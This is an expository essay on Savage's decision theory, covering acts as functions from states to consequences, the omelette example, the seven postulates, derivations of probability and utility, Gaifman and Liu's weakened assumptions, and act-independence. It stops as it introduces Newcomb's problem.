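# Actions as functions from states to consequences, and decisions under logical uncertainty

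## States, consequences and acts

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, among their options. Much of it concerns choice under uncertainty, where the result of an option depends on facts the agent does not know. For example, someone with an appointment can walk or take the bus, and the bus is quicker only if traffic is light. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes descriptive decision theory, which explains and predicts the choices people make, from normative decision theory, which concerns the choices they should make.

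Bradley credits the now standard way of setting out such problems to the American statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first edition 1954), Savage develops a theory of how an idealised rational person decides. The theory is built from states of the world, consequences for the person, and acts. An act is a mathematical function that assigns exactly one consequence to each state. This is an odd use of the word "act", and Savage's own example is the easiest way to understand it.

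### The omelette

In Savage's example, you have offered to finish making an omelette. Five good eggs are in a bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies unbroken beside it. The sixth egg must be either used in this omelette or wasted. You have three possible acts: break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away without looking.

| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
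|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, and five good eggs destroyed |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

The columns are states, the rows are acts and the cells are consequences. Let S be the set of states, which here has two members, good and rotten, and let C be the set of six consequences in the cells. Each row is then a function f: S → C, which is to say that it takes every member of S to one member of C. The top row is the function f₁ with

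f₁(good) = six-egg omelette
f₁(rotten) = no omelette, and five good eggs destroyed.

The saucer row is a second function, f₂, and the bottom row is a third, f₃. Once the two values of f₁ are specified, the theory does not need the bowl or the cracking of the shell.

A *state*, in Savage's definition, is "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". The "world" is the object the person is concerned about, and it can be as small as one egg. The description leaves out the egg's weight and colour because no consequence in the table depends on them. It must include anything that affects the consequence of an act under consideration. Suppose you are unsure whether one rotten egg really spoils an omelette of six. Then "rotten" is not yet a state, since it does not determine what you get from breaking the egg into the bowl. Savage's remedy is to use four states, one for each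 combination of the egg's condition and whether a rotten egg spoils the omelette. Each of the four entries in the top row is then definite. Savage thought it obvious that this remedy works generally, though he allowed that a thorough analysis "might not be trivial".

An *event* is a set of states. Savage also considers a dozen eggs, any of which may be rotten. That world has 2¹² = 4,096 states. The event that exactly one egg is rotten contains 12 of them, and the event that at least one is rotten contains all but one. If only one of the dozen is brown, "the brown egg is rotten" describes a single state of the small world containing only that egg, but in the larger world it describes an event of 2¹¹ states. So whether a sentence describes a state or an event depends on how large a world the person considers.

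Savage's events are timeless, unlike events in the ordinary sense, which happen at a time. We would ordinarily say that Lincoln's assassination is an event that occurred in 1865. Savage would instead say that Lincoln's assassination in 1865 is an event that *obtains*, meaning that the true state is among its members.

A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person, described in every respect the person cares about. Savage suggests one might call consequences "states of the person", as opposed to states of the world. His list of what they might involve includes money, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God, so the theory does not require the person to be selfish.

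### Preference among acts

Savage starts from *preference* between acts. Loosely, a person prefers f to g if they would choose f when f and g were the only acts available. The definition is loose because an indifferent person would still pick one of them. To detect indifference, Savage considers adding a tiny bonus to one of the acts in every state and seeing whether the choice follows the bonus. He concedes that this begs the question somewhat, because the tester must already know what the person would count as a small bonus. But he liked relying on introspection even less, and wanted decisions between acts to reveal preference, at least in principle.

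According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, which explains the choice but is not the choice itself. On either reading, the usual theory requires preferences to be complete (of any two options, the person ranks one at least as high as the other) and transitive (someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C).

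### When two acts are one

Savage writes that if two acts had the same consequence in every state, there would be no point in considering them two different acts. He therefore identifies an act with the function that assigns a consequence to each state.

The person chooses according to what may happen to her, and the consequences already include every part of that she cares about. If two rows of the table agree in every cell, she ends up with the same thing whichever row she picks, whatever the true state is, so she has no reason to prefer one to the other. Cracking the egg with the left hand and cracking it with the right are therefore the same act.

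People sometimes care how they do a thing. If the cook's left hand is sore, the soreness is something that happens to her, so it belongs in the cells, and the two rows no longer agree. The identity rule survives, but only because the description of the consequences has changed. Whether two acts count as the same therefore depends on how finely someone describes consequences, and Savage's own table is open to dispute on this point. He distinguishes a five-egg omelette with a good egg destroyed from a plain five-egg omelette. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, objects that a cook who throws the egg away unopened cannot perceive the difference, and so enters a single consequence in both cells of the bottom row. Savage's version seems defensible on his own definition, since a person can mind wasting good food without ever finding out that she has wasted it. But the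 two tables give different functions for what an onlooker would see as the same act.

In ordinary speech, an action is a bodily movement or an event that someone brings about. It happens at some place and time, and in some manner, such as quickly or clumsily. A function from states to consequences has no location, duration or manner. Savage accepts this and describes both acts and events in his theory as timeless.

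Actions and functions also do not match up one to one. Many movements can make up one act, as with the two hands, and one movement can belong to several acts. A cook who breaks the egg into the bowl and plans to have toast if it is rotten makes the same movement as a cook who plans to take the family out to breakfast in that case. Savage treats these as two different acts because he counts a whole plan as a single decision, and the two plans have different consequences if the egg is rotten.

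There are also functions that match no movement. With six consequences and two states, there are 6 × 6 = 36 functions from S to C, and three of them are available to the cook. One of the other 33 yields a six-egg omelette with no saucer to wash in both states. Gaifman and Liu (2018) point out in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* that, if the egg is rotten, carrying this out would mean making a good six-egg omelette from five good eggs and a rotten one. Another yields a six-egg omelette and a dirty saucer if the egg is good, and no omelette and no dirty saucer if it is rotten, so the cook would have to know which vessel to use before finding out about the egg. Karni calls courses of action that someone can implement "basic actions", and uses "conceivable acts" to include every function from states to consequences. The central theorem of Savage's book requires a person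 to have preferences among a great many functions that are merely conceivable.

### Expected utility

A table of consequences does not yet say which act to choose. For that the cook needs two sets of numbers. One is a probability P(s) for each state, which measures how confident she is that the state obtains. The other is a *utility* u(c) for each consequence, which measures how much she wants it. When there are finitely many states s₁, …, sₙ, the expected utility of an act f is

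EU(f) = P(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)·u(f(s₂)) + … + P(sₙ)·u(f(sₙ)).

An act's expected utility is the sum, across its row, of the utility in each cell multiplied by the probability of that cell's column. The recommendation is to choose an act with the highest expected utility among those available. Each column has the same probability in every row. This is reasonable for the omelette, because the egg is already good or rotten, whatever the cook decides to do with it.

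Here are some numbers for the omelette. They are invented, and nothing in Savage corresponds to them. Let the plain six-egg omelette have utility 10, and no omelette with five eggs destroyed utility 0. A six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash gets 9, and a five-egg omelette with a saucer to wash gets 7. A plain five-egg omelette gets 8, and a five-egg omelette with a good egg wasted gets 7. If the probability that the egg is good is 0.9, then

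EU(break into bowl) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0
EU(break into saucer) = 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8
EU(throw away) = 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 7.1

and the cook should break the egg straight into the bowl. Less confidence in the egg changes the answer:

| Probability that the egg is good (invented) | Break into bowl | Break into saucer | Throw away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | **9.0** | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | **8.6** | 7.2 |
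| 0.2 | 2.0 | 7.4 | **7.8** |

With these utilities, breaking the egg into the bowl is best if the probability that it is good is above 7/8, breaking it into the saucer is best between 1/3 and 7/8, and throwing it away is best below 1/3.

Utilities such as 9 usually get their meaning from lotteries. A *lottery* is a list of consequences with given probabilities, such as a 0.9 chance of a plain six-egg omelette and a 0.1 chance of no omelette. This lottery has expected utility 9 on the invented scale, so giving utility 9 to the six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash means that the cook would be indifferent between having it for certain and having the lottery. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so doubling every utility and adding three would not change the recommendations.

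The spacing between the utilities, however, can change which act is best. Suppose the cook minds losing the omelette much less, so that the worst consequence has utility 6 instead of 0. The order of the six consequences has not changed, but at a probability of 0.8 the bowl now has expected utility 9.2 and beats the saucer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a similar example about taking an umbrella, where two utility functions rank the outcomes in the same order but lead to opposite decisions.

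An act in Savage's sense specifies which consequence follows from each state, which a lottery leaves out. Given probabilities for the states, every act determines a lottery. For example, if the egg has a 0.9 chance of being good, breaking it into the bowl gives the lottery just described. But different acts can determine the same lottery. Suppose one bet pays ten dollars if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and a second bet pays ten dollars on tails and nothing on heads. The bets are different functions, and so different acts, but both give an even chance of ten dollars or nothing. Savage proves that a person who satisfies his axioms is indifferent between two such acts, but they are still different acts. Someone who came to suspect that the coin favoured heads would no longer be indifferent, though neither function would have changed.

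The worked example started with probabilities and utilities and used them to rank the acts. Savage instead starts with preferences among acts and derives the probabilities and utilities from them. Gaifman and Liu doubt that anyone deliberates like this. Their cook forms his preferences by considering how likely he thinks a rotten egg is and how much he dislikes washing saucers. They also note that the omelette example is too small for Savage's derivation, because with only two states, preferences among acts constrain the probabilities and utilities but don't determine them.

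The omelette is an unusually simple case because the condition of the egg does not depend on the cook's choice, and each act has exactly one consequence in each state. In other decisions, the state may not be independent of the choice if someone has already predicted it. When a person has to move several times, a single move may have no definite consequence until the other moves are specified, even though a complete plan would have one. We therefore need to ask which acts, options, moves or plans, as people use those terms, are functions from states to consequences.

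Uncertainty about mathematics raises a different difficulty. Savage remarks in a footnote that his idealised person, being perfectly logical, "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions", but real people often are. Someone offered a bet on whether the millionth decimal digit of π is even does not know what she will get, although only one answer is logically possible and so, strictly, the table has only one column. This leaves open how to define states and acts for an agent who has not worked out the mathematics.

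## Savage's theorem and what it requires of acts

An expected-utility calculation needs probabilities and utilities. Savage's main theorem derives both from preferences among acts. If a person's preferences satisfy seven postulates, then there are a probability P for events and a utility u for consequences such that, for all acts f and g, she ranks f at least as high as g exactly when EU(f) ≥ EU(g). P is unique, and u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Decision theorists call such a result a *representation theorem*. Her preferences have the same pattern as those of someone who calculates expected utilities, even if she calculates nothing herself.

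The probability is *finitely additive*, meaning that the probability of a union of finitely many non-overlapping events is the sum of their probabilities. Mathematicians usually require the same for infinite sequences of events. Savage left this requirement out because he thought rationality need not include understanding such a sophisticated idea.

Savage accepts that one could read the postulates as a crude theory of how people behave, but he wants to use them as norms, to "police my own decisions for consistency". He admits that he could not refute someone who knowingly violated them as a matter of taste.

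### The seven postulates

The notation f ≽ g means that the person ranks act f at least as high as act g, f ≻ g that she strictly prefers f, and f ~ g that she is indifferent. The letters w, x, y and z stand for consequences, and each also stands for the constant act that has that consequence in every state. The act fEg agrees with f in every state in the event E and with g in every other state. Gaifman and Liu call this way of combining acts "cut-and-paste". Savage never states that cutting and pasting two acts yields another act, but he takes it for granted, since his acts are arbitrary functions.

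**P1.** For all acts f, g and h, either f ≽ g or g ≽ f, and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.

Savage requires preferences among acts to be complete and transitive. This requirement does not depend on acts being functions, and would make equal sense for a ranking of holidays. Savage defends transitivity by introspection. When he notices that he prefers f to g, g to h and h to f, he feels the discomfort of having contradicted himself, and at least one of the three preferences disappears. He says less in defence of completeness. He considered letting some pairs of acts be incomparable, but guessed that this would prove a blind alley.

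**P2.** For all acts f, g, h and k and every event E, fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEk ≽ gEk.

Savage motivates P2 with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy. Savage calls this the *sure-thing principle*. He could not adopt it as a postulate in that form, because it refers to what a person would prefer if she knew something, and the theory contains no term for knowledge. P2 gets a similar effect by comparing acts. If two acts have the same consequences outside an event E, her preference between them should not depend on what those shared consequences are.

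Here is an example with a race between three horses.

| Bet | Alder wins | Birch wins | Cedar wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| g | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| f′ | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| g′ | $0 | $10 | $10 |

Bets f and g both pay nothing if Cedar wins. Bets f′ and g′ are the same as f and g, respectively, except that they pay ten dollars if Cedar wins. According to P2, someone who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′.

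P2 applies only if we can combine two acts into a third that matches one of them on an event and the other elsewhere, and the person must have preferences about these combined acts. P2 also lets us define conditional preference. We say f ≽ g *given E* if fEh ≽ gEh for some act h, and therefore for every h. An event is *null* if the person is indifferent among all acts given that event. Null events receive probability zero.

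**P3.** If E is not null, then x ≽ y given E if and only if x ≽ y.

P3 requires the person to rank consequences the same way whatever she learns about the state. In Savage's example, a woman going on a picnic can afford either a tennis racket or a bathing suit, but does not know whether the picnic will be near a court or near water. If the consequences are owning the racket and owning the suit, P3 fails, because she may prefer the racket overall and yet prefer the suit given that there is water. Savage answers that the consequences should instead be experiences, such as swimming with her friends or sitting on a beach with a useless racket while they swim. P3 also needs constant acts, because it compares an act that yields x in every state with one that yields y in every state.

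**P4.** If w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then wEx ≽ wFx if and only if yEz ≽ yFz.

Each of these four acts is a bet that gives a better prize if some event obtains and a worse prize otherwise. P4 requires that if a person would rather bet on E than on F for one pair of prizes, she would do so for every pair. Suppose the better prize is a share in the horse Alder, which is worth much more if Alder wins. Someone might then bet on Alder when the prize is the share but on Birch when the prize is cash, which would violate P4. Each prize has to be worth the same in every state, so P4 too relies on constant acts, combined so that one gives the prize if the event obtains and another gives it otherwise.

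**P5.** There are consequences x and y such that x ≻ y.

P5 requires at least two constant acts, one of which the person strictly prefers to the other. Without P5, a person who was indifferent to everything would satisfy the remaining postulates, and nothing about her beliefs could be inferred from her preferences.

**P6.** If f ≻ g, then for every consequence x there is a partition of S into finitely many events A₁, …, Aₙ such that, for each i, xAᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xAᵢg.

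A partition divides S into non-overlapping events that together cover it. P6 requires that, however good or bad x is, S can be partitioned into events so small that putting x on any one of them would not reverse the preference between f and g. The race violates P6 if its only states are the three possible winners, since a terrible x in any of them could easily reverse a preference. P6 therefore requires infinitely many states. It also rules out a consequence so bad that the person would refuse any chance of it, however small, in exchange for something she otherwise prefers.

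**P7.** If f ≽ g(s) given E for every state s in E, then f ≽ g given E. The same holds with both preferences reversed.

Here g(s) is the consequence of g in state s, treated as a constant act. Under P7, if f is at least as good, given E, as every consequence g might have in E, then f is at least as good as g given E. Savage needs P7 only for acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that P3 follows from Savage's other postulates. Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to "Savage's P3 Is Redundant"*, corrected that paper's statements of P5 and P6 and pointed out that the proof uses neither, so P3 follows from P1, P2, P4 and P7. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023) then showed that none of the remaining six postulates follows from the others. Removing P3 does little to reduce the demands on acts, because P4 to P7 all still require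 moving consequences from one state to another. Anyone who drops P7 by considering only acts with finitely many consequences has to restore P3.

### From bets to probabilities

The proof starts by comparing events through bets. Suppose someone prefers a bet that pays ten dollars if Alder wins to one that pays ten dollars if Birch wins, where each pays nothing otherwise. The prizes are the same, so her only reason to prefer the first bet is that she thinks Alder is more likely to win. Savage therefore defines E as *at least as probable as* F for a person if xEy ≽ xFy whenever x ≻ y. P5 guarantees that such a pair of prizes exists, and P4 guarantees that the comparison does not depend on which pair we use.

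We now have an ordering of events but no numbers. The ordering has four properties, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had proposed as axioms for comparing probabilities:

1. The ordering is complete and transitive, because preferences are, by P1.
2. Every event is at least as probable as the empty event, the one that contains no states. A bet on E pays x in E and y elsewhere, while a bet on the empty event pays y everywhere. P3 makes the first at least as good.
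3. The whole set S is more probable than the empty event. A bet on S is just the constant act x, a bet on the empty event is the constant act y, and x ≻ y.
4. If G overlaps neither E nor F, then E is at least as probable as F if and only if the union of E and G is at least as probable as the union of F and G.

The fourth property comes from P2. The bets f and g compare "Alder wins" with "Birch wins". Replacing $0 with $10 in the Cedar column turns them into f′ and g′, which compare "Alder or Cedar wins" with "Birch or Cedar wins". Under P2, the preference between the bets must stay the same, so the comparison between the events must too. The additivity of probability comes from this step. If the payoffs in the Cedar column couldn't be changed, nothing would connect the two comparisons.

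De Finetti's four properties do not by themselves guarantee that an ordering of events agrees with a probability. As Gaifman and Liu recount, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found in 1959 an ordering of the events formed from five states that has all four properties but agrees with no probability. P6 adds the condition needed to guarantee agreement.

To see how, suppose each state also specifies the results of ten tosses of a coin, and the bettor is indifferent between bets on any two of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. Each sequence then has probability 1/1,024 for her. If she would rather bet on Alder than on any set of 409 sequences, but would rather bet on any set of 410 than on Alder, her probability for Alder lies between 409/1,024 and 410/1,024, roughly 0.3994 to 0.4004. Twenty tosses would narrow this range to about a millionth.

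Savage proves from P6 that S has partitions that serve the same purpose as a coin, so he does not need to assume that anyone has one. He calls a partition *almost uniform* if the union of any r + 1 of its parts is at least as probable as the union of any r. Given such partitions with arbitrarily many parts, we can count how many parts it takes to match an event and divide by the total number of parts. As the total grows, this ratio converges to a probability for the event, and no other probability is consistent with the ordering.

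Most of the work goes into finding these partitions. Savage first divides an event into two main pieces and a leftover piece, so that either main piece together with the leftover is at least as probable as the other main piece. He then repeatedly moves part of the leftover into the main pieces. The part he moves is always at least as probable as what remains, so the leftover shrinks by at least half at every step. After infinitely many steps, he adds whatever remains of the leftover to the second piece, and the two pieces are equally probable halves of the event. Halving the halves gives quarters, then eighths, and so on.

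That last collection needs an extra assumption, because the two halves are unions of infinitely many events and the theory must count such unions as events. A *sigma-algebra* is a collection of events that is closed under countable unions and intersections, which combine at most as many events as there are whole numbers. With this assumption, Savage obtains a unique probability and also shows that, for every event A and every number ρ between 0 and 1, A contains a smaller event with probability exactly ρ × P(A). The derivation of utility uses this result.

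### From probabilities to utilities

Let x and y be two consequences with x ≻ y, and let their utilities be 1 and 0. If the person ranks a third consequence z between them, there is an event E such that she is indifferent between getting z for certain and a bet that yields x if E obtains and y otherwise. We then define u(z) = P(E).

If she prefers z to x, we look instead for an event E such that x ~ zEy, and set u(z) = 1/P(E). For example, if she is indifferent between x and an even chance of z or y, then u(z) = 2. If she ranks z below y, we look for an E such that y ~ xEz, and set u(z) = −P(E)/(1 − P(E)). Savage's own derivation follows the method John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for lotteries, but it leads to the same utilities.

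It remains to show that preferences follow expected utility. Take an act that yields z₁ in the event E₁, z₂ in E₂ and so on, up to zₙ in Eₙ, and suppose for simplicity that every zᵢ lies between x and y. Within E₁, replace z₁ by x on a part of E₁ that has the fraction u(z₁) of its probability, and by y on the rest. The axioms make the person indifferent to this replacement. Do the same within each of the other events. The act now yields only x or y, and the probability that it yields x is

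P(E₁)·u(z₁) + P(E₂)·u(z₂) + … + P(Eₙ)·u(zₙ),

which is the expected utility of the original act. Between two acts of this form, she prefers the one with the greater probability of x. P7 then extends the formula to acts with infinitely many consequences.

The probability is unique only if the utility of a consequence is the same in every state, as Baccelli (2021) stresses in *Expected Utility in 3D*. Textbook statements tend to leave this condition out. In the omelette example, with the earlier utilities and a probability of 0.9 that the egg is good, breaking the egg into the bowl has an expected utility of 9. If we change the probability of each state to 0.5, and multiply every utility in the "good" column by 1.8 and every utility in the "rotten" column by 0.2, that act still has an expected utility of 9, now as 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 0. The other two acts also keep their values. So the same preferences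 fit both a cook who is confident that the egg is good and a cook who thinks it as likely rotten as good but cares nine times as much about what happens if it is good.

P3 and P4 don't exclude the second cook, because she ranks consequences in the same order in both states and prefers the same bets as the first cook. Baccelli observes that, with finitely many states, one could describe all people who satisfy Savage's axioms as sharing a single probability distribution, even though they choose differently. He also points out that choices determine a person's desires far better than her beliefs, because the rescaling doesn't change how she ranks differences in utility within each state.

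The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concedes that the derived functions need not be what the agent actually believes and desires, but suggests that they best explain her preferences. That is plausible when we already have reason to think that each consequence is worth the same in every state, but we cannot get that reason from the preferences themselves. The theory recommends the same act either way, since the two cooks' expected utilities agree throughout.

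### A six-egg omelette in every state

The derivation measured the utility of z by comparing a bet with having z for certain, which is a constant act. This presupposes what Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, call the *constant-acts assumption*: for every consequence there is an act that has that consequence in every state. Savage's proof depends on this assumption, but it is not among his seven postulates and he never states it as an assumption. The derivation of probability needs only two constant acts, one for each prize, while the derivation of utility uses one for every consequence whose utility we want to know.

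For the omelette, this includes an act that yields a good six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. In another example, from Gaifman and Liu, a traveller can go to a nearby city by plane or train. One consequence of choosing the plane is arriving by plane at a certain time. The corresponding constant act would have her arrive by plane at that time even if the airline has cancelled the flight.

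The cook can imagine a miracle that turns a rotten egg into a good one, and the traveller can imagine something similar, but the theory also requires the cook to rank the miracle against washing a saucer and to settle the odds at which he would exchange it for a bet. One might defend this as an idealisation, since a theory that already supposes a person who makes no mistakes in logic could also suppose one who can compare fantasies with ordinary events. Gaifman and Liu reply that the many invented cases in decision theory are normally grounded in reality, and that an idealisation carried this far defeats the purpose of explaining a person's probabilities by their role in her decisions. Their reply is especially hard to answer on Savage's own terms, because he wanted decisions to reveal preferences and nobody can offer the cook a decision that involves this act.

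Describing the consequences differently tends not to avoid the problem, because a coarse description tends to violate P3, while a description detailed enough to satisfy P3 tends to make the constant act impossible. In the picnic example, "owning a tennis racket" can be a consequence in every state, but Savage rejected this description because the value of owning a racket depends on where the picnic is, which conflicts with P3. His replacement, sitting on a beach with a useless racket while one's friends swim, has a stable value because it includes the relevant facts about the location, so it cannot occur in a state where the picnic is nowhere near a beach.

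Some consequences escape this, the usual example being money, which can change hands whether or not an egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu consider replacing each cell of the omelette table with a sum that the cook values equally, but object that it is unclear what this equivalence means for someone whose task is to finish an omelette. Besides, much of the appeal of Savage's theory was that it could evaluate consequences other than winning and losing money, and pricing everything in dollars first would mean doing the difficult part of that evaluation without the theory.

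The decision theorist Peter Fishburn had put the problem more abstractly in 1970. Let W(s) be the set of consequences that are possible in the state s. These sets may differ from state to state, and if two of them have no members in common, no constant act could have a possible consequence in both states. Fishburn knew of no axiom system for expected utility that avoided assuming that all the W(s) were the same, and he left the question open.

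The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some consider nonsensical acts the main problem with Savage's result. It discusses them in connection with the Rectangular Field Assumption, which is that every function from states to consequences is an act. One response is to stop treating acts as functions, as Richard Jeffrey did with a different set of axioms. Gaifman and Liu keep the functions and ask how few constant acts the theorem requires.

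### What Gaifman and Liu weaken, and what it costs

Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts are enough, provided the person is not indifferent between them. With this assumption in place of the constant-acts assumption, Savage's derivation of probability still works, and they derive utility in a new way.

Suppose that receiving twenty dollars and receiving nothing both make sense whatever the condition of the egg, and give them utilities 1 and 0. We want the utility of a six-egg omelette, which is available only if the egg is good. Let A be the event that the egg is good, with P(A) = 0.9. Consider the act that yields the omelette in A and nothing otherwise, and compare it with bets that pay twenty dollars on some part B of A and nothing otherwise. If the cook is indifferent when P(B) = 0.45, then

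u(six-egg omelette) = P(B)/P(A) = 0.45/0.9 = 0.5.

The figures are invented, but the method is general. It measures a consequence only in the states where it can occur, then divides by the total probability of those states. It therefore doesn't require an act that yields the consequence in every state, such as one that produces a six-egg omelette even when the egg is rotten.

Their second result removes the sigma-algebra assumption and is much harder to prove than the first. Savage admitted that the assumption "may seem peculiar" in a theory whose probabilities are only finitely additive, but he saw no way around it. He needed it because he shrank a single leftover piece through infinitely many steps. Gaifman and Liu instead build a tree of divisions, each producing two main pieces and a leftover, so that a tree with k levels ends in 2ᵏ main pieces and a collection of leftovers. They show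 how to shrink all the leftovers together until their union is less probable than any non-null event chosen in advance. They can then stop after finitely many steps and add the whole leftover to one of the main pieces. The resulting 2ᵏ pieces form an almost uniform partition, which is all that the rest of Savage's argument requires to derive a unique probability.

Without a sigma-algebra, there may be no event within A that has exactly a given fraction of A's probability, but there are events that come as close to that fraction as we like. Gaifman and Liu show that this is enough to derive utility. A countable collection of events is therefore sufficient, whereas Savage needed at least as many events as there are real numbers. In some of these smaller models, no event has a probability of exactly one half. Gaifman and Liu also show that a decision problem with finitely many states can be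 enlarged into one that satisfies P1 to P6, provided that it satisfies the first five postulates and some probability fits the ordering of its events. The enlargement splits states, much as adding coin tosses splits each outcome of the race.

The resulting theorem is narrower. It covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences, and it assigns utilities only to consequences that some act yields in a non-null event. Savage had anticipated the first restriction and resisted it, because the argument for it would also rule out infinite sets throughout applied mathematics, where they make many problems far simpler. That argument is that finitely many consequences are enough for practical purposes, since the length of a human life, for example, may as well be rounded to the nearest microsecond. Gaifman and Liu answer that the theory is meant to give personal probability a philosophical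 foundation, and that Savage himself declined, on philosophical grounds, to adopt countable additivity despite its convenience. They seem to be right about decisions by actual people, who choose among finitely many options, but the restriction is a greater loss for a statistician choosing an estimate of a continuous quantity.

The 2015 version of Gaifman and Liu's theory has a further drawback, because it lets the utility of a consequence depend on the event in which it occurs. Two acts that give the same consequences with the same probabilities therefore need not be equally good. This means that a theorem of Savage's fails, and that an act's lottery over consequences no longer includes everything that matters to the person.

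The two-constant-act theorem removes impossible consequences, but Gaifman and Liu keep in full Savage's assumption that cutting two acts along an event and joining the pieces always gives another act. The cook must therefore still rank acts that he could carry out only if he knew the egg's condition in advance, such as using the bowl if the egg is good and the saucer if it is rotten.

### Checking the conditions

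*Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) argues that even the case for Savage's axioms as norms depends on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted, though authors who cite the theorem often describe the axioms as common sense. Shafer proposes treating an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares a decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The comparison is convincing for only some decisions. The bets in Savage's proof suit this reading well because they turn every decision into a gamble, but Shafer's conclusion is weaker than the one Savage wanted.

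In *Foundations of Probability*, the first of a series of posts on the internet forum LessWrong about bets on difficult mathematical problems, Manfred (2014) wrote that Savage's axioms require an agent's actions to be consistent "in commonsensical ways". Wei Dai replied in a comment that this was a common way of overselling the theorem, and that one has to understand the axioms in detail to decide whether they apply. He said he was not arguing against using probabilities for mathematics, but thought the case for it needed more work than the post contained.

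Dai's example was a driver who cannot tell which of two motorway intersections he has reached. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who introduced this problem, had remarked that whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on what he does at the first, whereas a state in Savage's theory must be independent of the act. Dai thought that much of the later literature had made no progress because it ignored this. Manfred amended the post and conceded that if an outcome depends on something outside the states, such as the agent's own strategy, the theorem does not apply to the agent's actions, though it may still apply to strategies.

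The proof gives us a list of things to check. The first three conditions concern the object that we want to treat as an act:

1. It has exactly one consequence in each state. Otherwise it is not a function from states to consequences.
2. Choosing it does not affect which state obtains. The derivation yields one probability for all acts, and as Baccelli notes, preferences violate the axioms if they call for probabilities that vary with the act while utilities stay fixed. What kind of independence this requires depends on how one understands states.
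3. Its consequences include everything about it that the agent cares about, and the agent ranks them the same way in every state. P3 and P4 fail otherwise.

The others concern the collection of acts to which it belongs:

4. The agent can rank any two members of the collection. This is P1.
5. Any two members can be cut along an event and joined, and the result is also a member. P2 needs this, and so does every bet in the proof.
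6. The collection contains at least two constant acts that are not equally good. Savage's own derivation of utility requires one for each consequence.
7. The events divide finely enough for P6, which takes infinitely many of them. Savage's proof requires a sigma-algebra of events as well.

Breaking an egg into a bowl meets the first three conditions. The three acts in Savage's table do not together meet the fifth, sixth or seventh, so the proof needs preferences about many other functions. However, conditions 4 to 7 matter only if we want to derive probabilities and utilities from preferences. Someone who already has a probability for each state and a utility for each consequence can calculate the expected utility of any option that meets the first three. Failing the first or second condition is more serious. If an option has no definite consequence in some state, the calculation lacks a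 utility for that state, and if the option affects the state, no single set of state probabilities can be used for every option.

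## What counts as a state

The cook can use "good" and "rotten" as states because the egg's condition does not depend on what she does with it. This requirement, that the state not depend on the agent's choice of act, is called *act-independence*. It could not be one of Savage's postulates, because he assigns probabilities to events, and acts are not events. Skyrms (1990) notes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that the probability of a state given an act does not exist in Savage's framework. We therefore have to check act-independence when we draw up the table, and the result depends on which kind of dependence we mean.

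### Causes, evidence and logic

*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) discusses a person deciding whether to smoke. Suppose avoiding cancer is worth 100 to her and the pleasure of smoking is worth 1. These numbers and the risks below are invented.

| Act | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 101 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | 100 | 0 |

One act *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Smoking dominates not smoking because it is better by 1 in both columns. If smoking has no effect on her risk of cancer, she should therefore smoke, however likely cancer is. But if smoking causes cancer and would raise her risk from 2% to 20%, then smoking has an expected utility of 0.8 × 101 + 0.2 × 1 = 81, while not smoking has 0.98 × 100 = 98. The dominance argument fails in this case because it compares the acts only within each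 column, and smoking makes the worse column more likely.

The Fisher smoking hypothesis, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, instead explains the correlation by a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. Smokers would still get cancer more often, so smoking would still be evidence that a person will get it. But quitting would not lower a smoker's risk, because it would not change her genes. Schmidtz and Wright conclude that dominance reasoning is correct if we know this hypothesis is true.

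They also recount a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Joe's father is either Tom or Stu, and Stu died of a heritable disease that is genetically linked to an academic bent. Joe would prefer an academic career, but he reasons that if he chooses athletics, he is less likely to be Stu's son. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose athletics for this reason, since Joe cannot change who his father is.

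An act and a state can also be linked by logic. Suppose a coin has landed but is still covered, and you have to guess which side is up. Let the states be "the guess is right" and "the guess is wrong". If the coin shows heads and you guess heads, it follows logically that the guess is right. Which state obtains therefore depends on what you guess, even though your guess doesn't affect the coin or give any evidence about it. Harder cases arise when the state is a fact about what the agent's own reasoning will conclude.

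### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 Nozick published a puzzle that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast your choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast that you would take only that box. Suppose its forecasts are right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and you care only about the expected amount of money.

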